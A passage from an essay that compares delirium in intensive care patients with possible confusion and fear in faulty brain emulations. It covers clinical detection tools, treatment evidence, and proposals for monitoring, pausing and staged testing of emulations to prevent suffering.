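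A patient can keep believing a wrong explanation because they cannot test it properly. One woman dreamt that a criminal gang had kidnapped her and cut off her little finger. When she woke up, she counted her fingers again and again. This was the right check, but her brain could not carry it out, so she found only four each time.

The balloon and the missing finger are difficult to explain by the setting alone, since a get-well balloon is not a threat and she had all her fingers. But a failure to check does not explain why so many of the mistakes are frightening. Perhaps the brain raises a lot of false alarms even in health, because overlooking a real danger is usually worse than being startled by a coat on a door. In the simplest version of this idea,

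fears = alarms × (1 − share dismissed)

Suppose a healthy person has 20 alarms an hour and dismisses 95% of them, which leaves one fear. If delirium lowers the share dismissed to 50%, the same alarms leave ten fears. If excess noradrenaline also doubles the number of alarms, the delirious person has 20 fears an hour, whereas a healthy person with the same excess has two. These numbers are invented, but they show how the explanations can all be true and how the causes they describe can amplify one another's effects.

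The interviews have limits as evidence. Darbyshire and colleagues did not see medical records and could not confirm that the patients had been delirious. Some of the hospital stays were years before the interviews. The details of the delusions rarely matched what had happened on the ward. One man remembered going round and round in tubes of metal and ice at junction 22 of the M62 motorway, which is hard to trace to anything in a hospital.

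### Tubes, restraint and strangers

Some of the fear has a real basis, since a patient on a ventilator cannot speak and may be dying. One man in the UK interviews became more afraid when he understood where he was, because he saw people on the ward who seemed close to death and concluded that he must be too.

AACN's *Patient Interviews Provide ICU Delirium Insight* (2015) summarises interviews with ten patients who had been delirious in intensive care. Being unable to move or communicate left them frustrated and afraid. Hallucinations, weakness and physical restraint made the fear worse.

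Bodily discomfort also contributes to the fear. Lange, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Patients’ and Relatives’ Experiences of Delirium in the Intensive Care Unit*, interviewed eight patients in Poland, some of whom had been desperately thirsty. One calmed down a little when a nurse brought an ice cube, but a few hours later another nurse shouted at the patient for asking for more. An emulation without a body might not feel thirst, but one with a badly simulated body might feel it all the time.

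How people treat a delirious patient seems to greatly affect the patient's distress. *Delirium‐Related Distress of Hospitalised Older Adults* reviews 14 interview studies and reports that patients became more distressed when nurses scolded them, rushed them or asked questions too quickly. Calm speech and hand-holding helped. *Delirium-related distress in hospital*, a review of 57 studies by Campbell, DiGiacomo and colleagues, reports that familiar people helped patients feel safe. Talking to staff helped too, but only if the staff had not appeared in the patient's hallucinations.

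These findings suggest that surroundings can change the fear while the illness stays the same, since a relative's visit presumably does not cure an infection. However, a relative can also do the checking that the patient cannot. *Being a patient in the intensive care unit* quotes a woman who was sure that kidnappers had taken her to Thailand and drugged her, until her husband told her that she was in hospital. The comfort of familiar people is therefore evidence for the failed-checking explanation as well as for the effect of the setting.

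Reassurance does not always work. The woman with the necklace also believed that one of the doctors was trying to kill her. She felt that staff should have understood that this was true from her point of view, and that nobody could have convinced her otherwise.

The intensive care setting cannot fully explain the fear, because people react to it so differently. One participant in *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well* had been in intensive care several times, and remembered some stays as fairly positive and one as frightening and full of nasty hallucinations. Another felt "fantastically cocooned" there. Terror can also begin before a patient reaches the hospital. *The Meaning of Critical Illness for People Suffering From COVID-19* quotes a patient who had nightmares at home about drowning and being welded into a car. The patient did not yet have a breathing tube, though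 the illness may already have made it hard to breathe.

### Protectors, flowers and a tiring lift

The pleasant and comic memories need explaining too. *Memories of being injured and patients' care trajectory after physical trauma* describes a woman who hallucinated people sitting above her bed. One of them, "Daniel", threw pieces of paper at her, and another, "Michael", defended her. She was still grateful to Michael afterwards, though a bit annoyed that he had not been firmer with the others. When she told people about it, they laughed. Other patients dreamt of flowers and beautiful colours, or of going on a journey with the staff.

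A patient in *Being a patient in the intensive care unit* dreamt she had to drive a lift up and down while faces watched her through small windows. When she was exhausted, they pricked her with a needle and told her she was dead. She thought this was "not so bad", because driving the lift was such hard work.

Failed checking can easily explain these episodes, because a brain that cannot test its ideas will accept pleasant and silly ones along with threats. Excess noradrenaline explains them less well, unless noradrenaline was low at the time. The setting could explain some of them, if kind nurses led to pleasant dreams. But in the lift dream she was relieved to hear that she was dead, which would terrify most people, so even a threatening event need not cause fear.

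Some patients may also steer their thoughts away from fear. *Psychosocial coping with intensive care delirium*, a review, cites a Swedish study in which patients on ventilators coped by imagining themselves in pleasant places. This requires some control over what they experience, so they may not have been deeply delirious at the time.

The brain's failure to check its alarms properly seems to be the best explanation for elaborate terrors such as a murderous doctor or a missing finger. Noradrenaline and the setting probably affect how many alarms arise. If this is right, an emulation could have such terrors without a sick body or a hospital around it, though perhaps fewer of them.

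### Three emulations with the same fault

Suppose a team runs three emulations from the same scan, and the synapses in all three recover too slowly after use. The fault leaves each emulation about as confused as a moderately delirious patient. One has no sensory input, another is in a calm simulated room, and the third undergoes test after test. If they can have experiences, how afraid would each be?

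The answers in the table are inferences from the research on patients. Nobody has tested them, and each column assumes that only one explanation is true.

| Emulation | Excess noradrenaline | Failed checking | Frightening setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensory input | afraid if the fault raises noradrenaline | afraid of some of what it imagines | very afraid if it notices that it cannot see, move or speak |
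| Calm room | about equally afraid | less afraid, but may misread harmless things | mostly calm |
| Repeated testing | at least as afraid, since stress activates noradrenaline cells | more afraid, with more to misread | very afraid |

An emulation cut off from its senses would have no tubes or strangers to fear, but it would remember having a body. If it tried to move or call out, nothing would happen, which would be like an extreme form of restraint. A more confused emulation might not notice, and might live in a world of its own, as the Barcelona doctor did. Nobody could tell it that this world, pleasant or terrifying, was not real.

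The calm room would have a window, a clock and perhaps the voice of someone the person loved. It could still frighten them if the simulation were crude. One patient in the UK interviews saw the people around him as plasticine figures, and some of the COVID-19 patients saw staff in protective clothing as LEGO figures. In an early virtual room, people might look like that. A healthy person would blame the graphics, but a confused emulation might come up with a more frightening explanation.

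The third emulation's operators might ask it for the date, show it some objects, change a setting and start again. This would resemble the rapid questioning that upsets patients. If the emulation came to believe a tester was trying to hurt it, reassurance from that tester would probably stop helping.

If the explanations combine as in the formula above, two emulations with identical faults could differ greatly in how often they feel fear. Suppose each dismisses half of its alarms. The one in the calm room, with four alarms an hour, would feel fear twice an hour, while the one under testing, with 40 alarms an hour, would feel it 20 times.

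Comparing the three emulations could distinguish between the explanations better than any hospital study, because doctors cannot put the same delirious patient in three situations at once. If the emulation in the calm room were as frightened as the one being tested, the surroundings could not be the main cause. The team could then reduce the effect of noradrenaline in a fourth copy without changing anything else, which dexmedetomidine cannot do in a patient. If that copy were still confused but no longer afraid, noradrenaline would be the likely cause of the fear.

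## How a confused emulation could be recognised and helped

A team could learn from comparing three emulations with the same fault only if it could measure how confused and how frightened each one was. Hospitals have quick tests for confusion, but these do not measure fear.

### Letters, months and missed patients

Intensive care units often detect delirium with the CAM-ICU (Confusion Assessment Method for the Intensive Care Unit), which works for patients who cannot speak because of a breathing tube. It has four criteria: a sudden change or fluctuation in mental state, inattention, an altered level of consciousness and disorganised thinking. A patient counts as delirious if they meet the first two and either of the others. To test attention, the examiner reads out ten letters and asks the patient to squeeze the examiner's hand at every A. More than two errors count as inattention.

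In the 4AT, a delirium test common on other wards, the patient recites the months backwards from December. The test also scores alertness, orientation and recent change. A patient who is too drowsy to begin the months still gets points towards delirium.

*Delirium Management in Critical Care* (Marjanovic, Berisavac et al., 2025) reports that two research nurses using the CAM-ICU detected 100% and 93% of delirious patients (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98% and 100% of the others (specificity). *Delirium screening in the intensive care unit using emerging QEEG techniques* (Hunter, Crouch et al., 2020) cites a much lower sensitivity in routine use, 47%, and only 31% for hypoactive delirium.

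Suppose that 40 of 100 quiet patients have hypoactive delirium. At a sensitivity of 31%, the test detects about 12 of them and misses 28. If it also wrongly flags 3 of the other 60, 85 patients pass, and about a third of those are delirious.

Staff easily overlook delirium in a patient who lies still. Delirium also fluctuates, so two tests a day, each lasting a minute or two, can miss it if they fall in the clearer spells. Deeply sedated patients cannot take the test, so Marjanovic and colleagues advise staff to record that testing was impossible and try again later, which avoids mistaking sedation for delirium.

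### What a bedside EEG adds

An EEG does not need the patient's cooperation. Studies of portable EEG devices often report accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with delirium scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. An AUC alone does not determine sensitivity or specificity, which depend on where doctors set the cut-off.

Yamanashi and colleagues describe a test of DeltaScan, which detects slow waves in a four-minute recording from two electrodes. Its AUC was 0.71 for delirium but 0.86 for acute encephalopathy, which fits the distinction between the two. A study of 58 patients with another device reported an AUC of 0.87 to 0.88 for delirium. A third group claimed 97% accuracy using machine learning, but had data from only 13 patients.

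The pattern to look for is also uncertain. Hunter and colleagues compared five delirious patients with five others in intensive care and could tell the groups apart using three electrodes. The delirious patients had more slow activity, less fast activity and weaker connectivity. They also had more alpha activity, whereas most studies find less, so an alarm triggered by a drop in alpha would have missed them.

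### Testing a patient with no hands

An emulation without speech or movement could not take the CAM-ICU as written. But its operators could read every value in the model, so they might find an answer that the emulation could not express. The table lists possible substitutes inferred from the hospital tests.

| Sign | Evidence in a patient | Possible evidence in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Recent change | relatives and medical notes | the donor's recordings and earlier runs |
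| Inattention | wrong squeezes in the letter test | activity in the neurons that would have moved the hand |
| Altered alertness | response to a voice | activity compared with the donor's when awake, drowsy and asleep |
| Disorganised thinking | answers to yes-or-no questions | attempted answers, if operators can decode them |
| Slow rhythm | EEG | an EEG calculated from the model and corrected for running speed |

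The letter test would still require working hearing. An emulation with no sensory input could not hear the letters, so its failure to respond would not show whether it could pay attention.

The donor's recordings would be especially useful, because people's normal rhythms differ. Suppose the donor's alpha rhythm averaged 10.0 Hz over many sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the emulation's rhythm is 9.1 Hz, the difference in standard deviations is

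(9.1 − 10.0) / 0.3 = −3

A brain rhythm of 9.1 Hz (an invented figure) would seem normal to a doctor who had never met the donor, but it is a clear warning when compared with the donor's own earlier recordings. Those recordings would have to come from before the scan, ideally with the donor calm, startled, tired and under anaesthetic. They could not cover every neuron in a living brain, so a faulty emulation might match all of them and still differ in ways too fine for them to show.

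### Looking for distress

A slowed rhythm is a good reason to suspect dysfunction, but even a perfect measurement of it would not, on its own, show whether the emulation was suffering. In the 1945 experiments, K's rhythm slowed similarly when he was jolly on alcohol and when he was anxious on insulin. Rhythms also slow in ordinary deep sleep.

Operators could look for fear by comparing activity in the emulated amygdala and locus coeruleus with recordings from the donor's brain when the donor was frightened. A close match would be a good reason to stop the run. The lack of a match would be weaker evidence that the emulation was calm, because the fault might have changed the pattern that fear produces.

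The operators could also ask the emulation whether it was afraid. If they could decode an attempted squeeze, one squeeze could mean yes and two could mean no. They would first have to check that the emulation could follow this instruction, for example by asking whether a stone floats on water. A "yes" from a confused emulation should count heavily as evidence of fear, though a "no" would not rule fear out.

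### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Before they wrote about Emma, Saad and Bradley proposed a strategy for preventing suffering in digital minds, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent:

1. *Access.* Create an advanced digital mind only if some normally functioning human could in principle turn into it through gradual replacement of parts. Each step may replace at most a tenth of the system and must preserve how the parts affect one another. Nobody has to carry out the replacement. By the dancing qualia argument, the system's experiences should then be similar to the human's.
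2. *Monitor.* Watch for the internal states and behaviour that accompany suffering in humans.
3. *Prevent.* Keep the system out of those states, either by shielding it from whatever causes them or by changing how it processes what it encounters.

Saad and Bradley think this strategy suits brain emulation better than it suits machine learning, because an emulation copies the brain's organisation and a trained network almost certainly would not.

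A systemic error could make all three steps fail. Suppose an emulation's delays are a third too long and its developers do not know. They check the design, conclude that it matches a healthy human and run it. The design would pass the access test, but the program they run would not. Monitoring could then miss suffering, because the known signs of it come from brains with normal timing.

The argument behind the access step also fails for a confused emulation, because it applies only to rational, healthy minds. Saad and Bradley's definition of normal functioning excludes people with cognitive impairments or psychiatric disorders and people on drugs.

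They consider extending the access step to people with impairments or on certain drugs, provided we know what those people experience. This could help with a fault that closely resembles a drug's effect, but not with a numerical artefact that no human brain has had.

A stricter version of the strategy, which Saad and Bradley mention in a note and consider morally preferable, deals with the problem much better. It allows a system to enter only states that clearly indicate an absence of suffering. An emulation in an unrecognisable state could keep running under the ordinary version because it showed no known sign of distress, but the stricter version would require its operators to stop it once they could no longer tell whether it was suffering.

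The strategy leaves developers almost no way to reach a working emulation by trial and error. Saad and Bradley reject building a system to find out whether it passes, because by then a being that might suffer would already exist. They hope that theory and experiments on neurons will let developers verify a design in advance. That seems optimistic for a model with billions of adjustable values, given how much tuning the fly models needed.

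### Correct the cause first

According to Jiang and Gunther, correcting the underlying medical problem is the only definitively proven treatment for delirium. A drug aimed at one chemical can do little, as the haloperidol trials illustrate. Jiang and Gunther found five randomised trials that compared haloperidol with a placebo in delirious intensive care patients. One ended early because it could not recruit enough people. In the other four, haloperidol did not improve the main outcome, which was either the number of days free of delirium and coma or the number of deaths.

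The doses varied widely. The average was 5.6 mg a day in the EuRIDICE trial, the median was 8.3 mg in Andersen's trial and 11 mg in Girard's, and Garg's allowed up to 30 mg. In Girard's trial, staff doubled the dose if a patient still tested positive for delirium, and even quiet patients could receive 20 mg a day. None of these regimens worked, so the trials are unlikely to have failed because the doses were too low.

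Jiang and Gunther object that the trials mostly measured the wrong thing. Psychiatrists give haloperidol to relieve agitation and psychosis, and only EuRIDICE measured such symptoms directly. Besides the fall in agitation described earlier, that trial found less use of benzodiazepines, sedatives that can worsen delusional memories. This is a reasonable defence of giving haloperidol to some patients, but it does not suggest that the drug ends delirium.

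A team might likewise turn down a confused emulation's simulated dopamine and wait, but the emulation might then cause less trouble while staying just as confused. Borrowing a treatment from the wrong illness could also do harm. Drugs that strengthen GABA help in alcohol withdrawal but would worsen the delirium of liver failure, in which GABA activity is already too high. Strengthening simulated GABA could similarly worsen confusion in an emulation with overactive inhibition.

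Unlike a doctor, the team could change a wrong delay or synaptic constant directly. Finding which one to change would be harder, and every trial correction on the whole emulation might put it through another frightening run. The team could do much of the search on small, separate pieces of the network, comparing each with living tissue, before running the whole brain again.

The next step is to reorient and comfort the patient. Many intensive care units follow a bundle of measures that includes treating pain, lightening sedation, getting patients moving early and involving their families. Marjanovic and colleagues link such bundles to less frequent, shorter and milder delirium. In one analysis, patients who received at least 60% of the bundle were less likely to die in hospital, at an extra short-term cost of $3,920. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but this was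 not a randomised trial, and healthier patients may have received more of the bundle because they could get out of bed more easily.

Operators could comfort a confused emulation by giving it a steady day and night, playing a familiar voice slowed to its own speed, and running fewer tests. These measures would not correct a wrong constant in the simulation. A patient made delirious by an infection needs comfort because the infection takes days to clear and nobody can switch the patient off in the meantime. Operators can switch an emulation off, so they should rely on comfort only when they have a good reason to keep it running.

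### Pausing

Pausing an emulation immediately stops any fear it may feel. No time passes for the emulation during the pause, so it cannot be bored or dread what comes next. When it resumes, it continues from the same moment, with the same fault and the same fear. Pausing gives the operators time to find the cause but does not treat it.

The operators would have to react quickly as measured in the emulation's time. Ars Technica notes that software brains could easily run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, a ten-second delay would leave the emulation afraid for about 116 days of its own time. At a hundredth of human speed, it would experience the same delay as a tenth of a second. Early runs should therefore be slow, even if the computer could go faster.

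Deleting a confused emulation raises harder questions than pausing it. MercatorNet asks whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies exist, and whether repeatedly deleting copies would respect its dignity. Pausing avoids some of these difficulties because the emulation could still recover. But a pause could last forever, and a team that stored confused emulations and never worked on them again would have done something close to killing them.

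### Restoring an earlier state

Operators could also restore the emulation from a copy saved before the confusion began. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulation could die and be restored from a backup, losing only the memories it had formed since the backup was made. He regards this as a partial death that does not seem as bad as an ordinary one.

Restoring an emulation to a state saved before an episode of confusion removes the memory of the episode, but the emulation still went through it. The restored copy benefits because it avoids nightmares and lasting delusions like those of the Polish heart patient.

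If the wrong constant was there from the start, the saved state contains it too, and the restored emulation will probably become confused again. The team has to correct the fault before restoring the emulation.

How much an emulation loses by being restored from an earlier copy depends on when the fault appeared. If it was confused from its first moment, restoring the original scan erases nothing it would want to keep. If it lived well for three weeks before an update lengthened its delays, restoring the scan would erase those weeks too. Saving a copy every hour would limit the loss. The team should also ask the emulation in advance, while it is thinking clearly, whether it would rather forget a delirium or remember it.

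The ease of restoring an emulation from a backup could make developers careless. Live Science describes an emulation that volunteers for a painful experiment, expecting someone to delete the suffering copy and replace it with a backup. The volunteer's consent may matter morally, but the copy still feels the pain. Restoring a confused emulation would not undo any suffering either, and that emulation would not have consented to it.

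### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg has suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers. He told Ars Technica that these could work much better than real ones, because the programmer would "literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain". This could spare an emulation with a badly simulated body a lot of discomfort.

Ars Technica points out that the proposal assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. This is a serious limitation for delirium, because a patient in no pain could still believe that the staff were murderers. Most of the elaborate terrors that patients describe seem to come from failing to check a false alarm, and a painkiller would not correct that failure.

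A virtual anxiety drug might do more. Programmers could weaken the effect of noradrenaline, or imitate pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. Saad and Bradley discuss copying that condition, and compressing the range of bad feelings so that the worst stimuli cause only mild ones. Each of these would make another system-wide change to an emulation that is already faulty. It could also remove the signs of fear without removing the fear. Virtual drugs therefore make most sense when the operators must keep a confused emulation running, for instance to question it about a fault they cannot find any other way.

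### A proposal for staged tests

The following plan is a proposal that combines hospital practice, animal research and the stricter version of Access, Monitor, Prevent.

1. Start with flies. Give a simulated fly a task that requires attention, introduce timing, parameter and chemical faults, and check whether an automatic alarm detects them.
2. Repeat the test in a mouse emulation and compare it with living mice. Yamanashi and colleagues describe rodents whose EEGs slow and whose behaviour changes after inflammation or surgery. If the alarm misses these changes in real mice, it is not ready for an emulation.
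3. Test separate parts of the human model, such as a patch of cortex, against recordings from living tissue.
4. Run the whole human emulation slowly for one second of its own time. Examine the result, then allow ten seconds, then a hundred. The sixth run would last just over a day.

The mouse stage needs its own protections. Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that the United Kingdom requires licences for the project, the people and the institution in experiments on living vertebrates, and that each application must weigh harms against benefits. A mouse emulation could come under the same system. *Access, Monitor, Prevent* does not yet cover this stage, because its access step compares digital minds only with humans, and Saad and Bradley leave its extension to other animals for later work.

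The proposed stopping rules are:

- Pause the run if any chosen measure leaves the donor's healthy range, whether or not the emulation seems distressed.
- Pause it if the emulation signals fear, asks to stop or can no longer answer questions it answered before.
- Restart only after finding the cause, correcting it and restoring a state from before the fault took effect.
- Return to the previous stage if the same problem appears twice.

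An alarm this sensitive would often be wrong. If it checked the emulation once per second of emulated time, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check, it would go off at least once in 97% of healthy hour-long runs. A false alarm in a hospital can lead to an unnecessary drug, but here it leads to a pause, which delays the team and does not harm the emulation. It is therefore reasonable to accept many false alarms to miss fewer frightened emulations.

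The rules cannot make the first second safe, because an emulation could be terrified before any alarm went off. Short runs could also miss slow faults, such as synapses that drift over several days. A team that considers even one second of terror unacceptable should stop after the third stage, though it would then never learn whether the whole model works.

Somebody outside the team should have the power to stop a run and refuse a restart, because the developers will want to continue. Chomanski argues that conscious emulations will probably be vulnerable, and one too confused to object would be especially vulnerable. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, legal representatives consented on behalf of the delirious patients. A donor could name a representative before the scan and leave instructions on whether to restart a faulty emulation or keep it paused until someone understands what went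 wrong.
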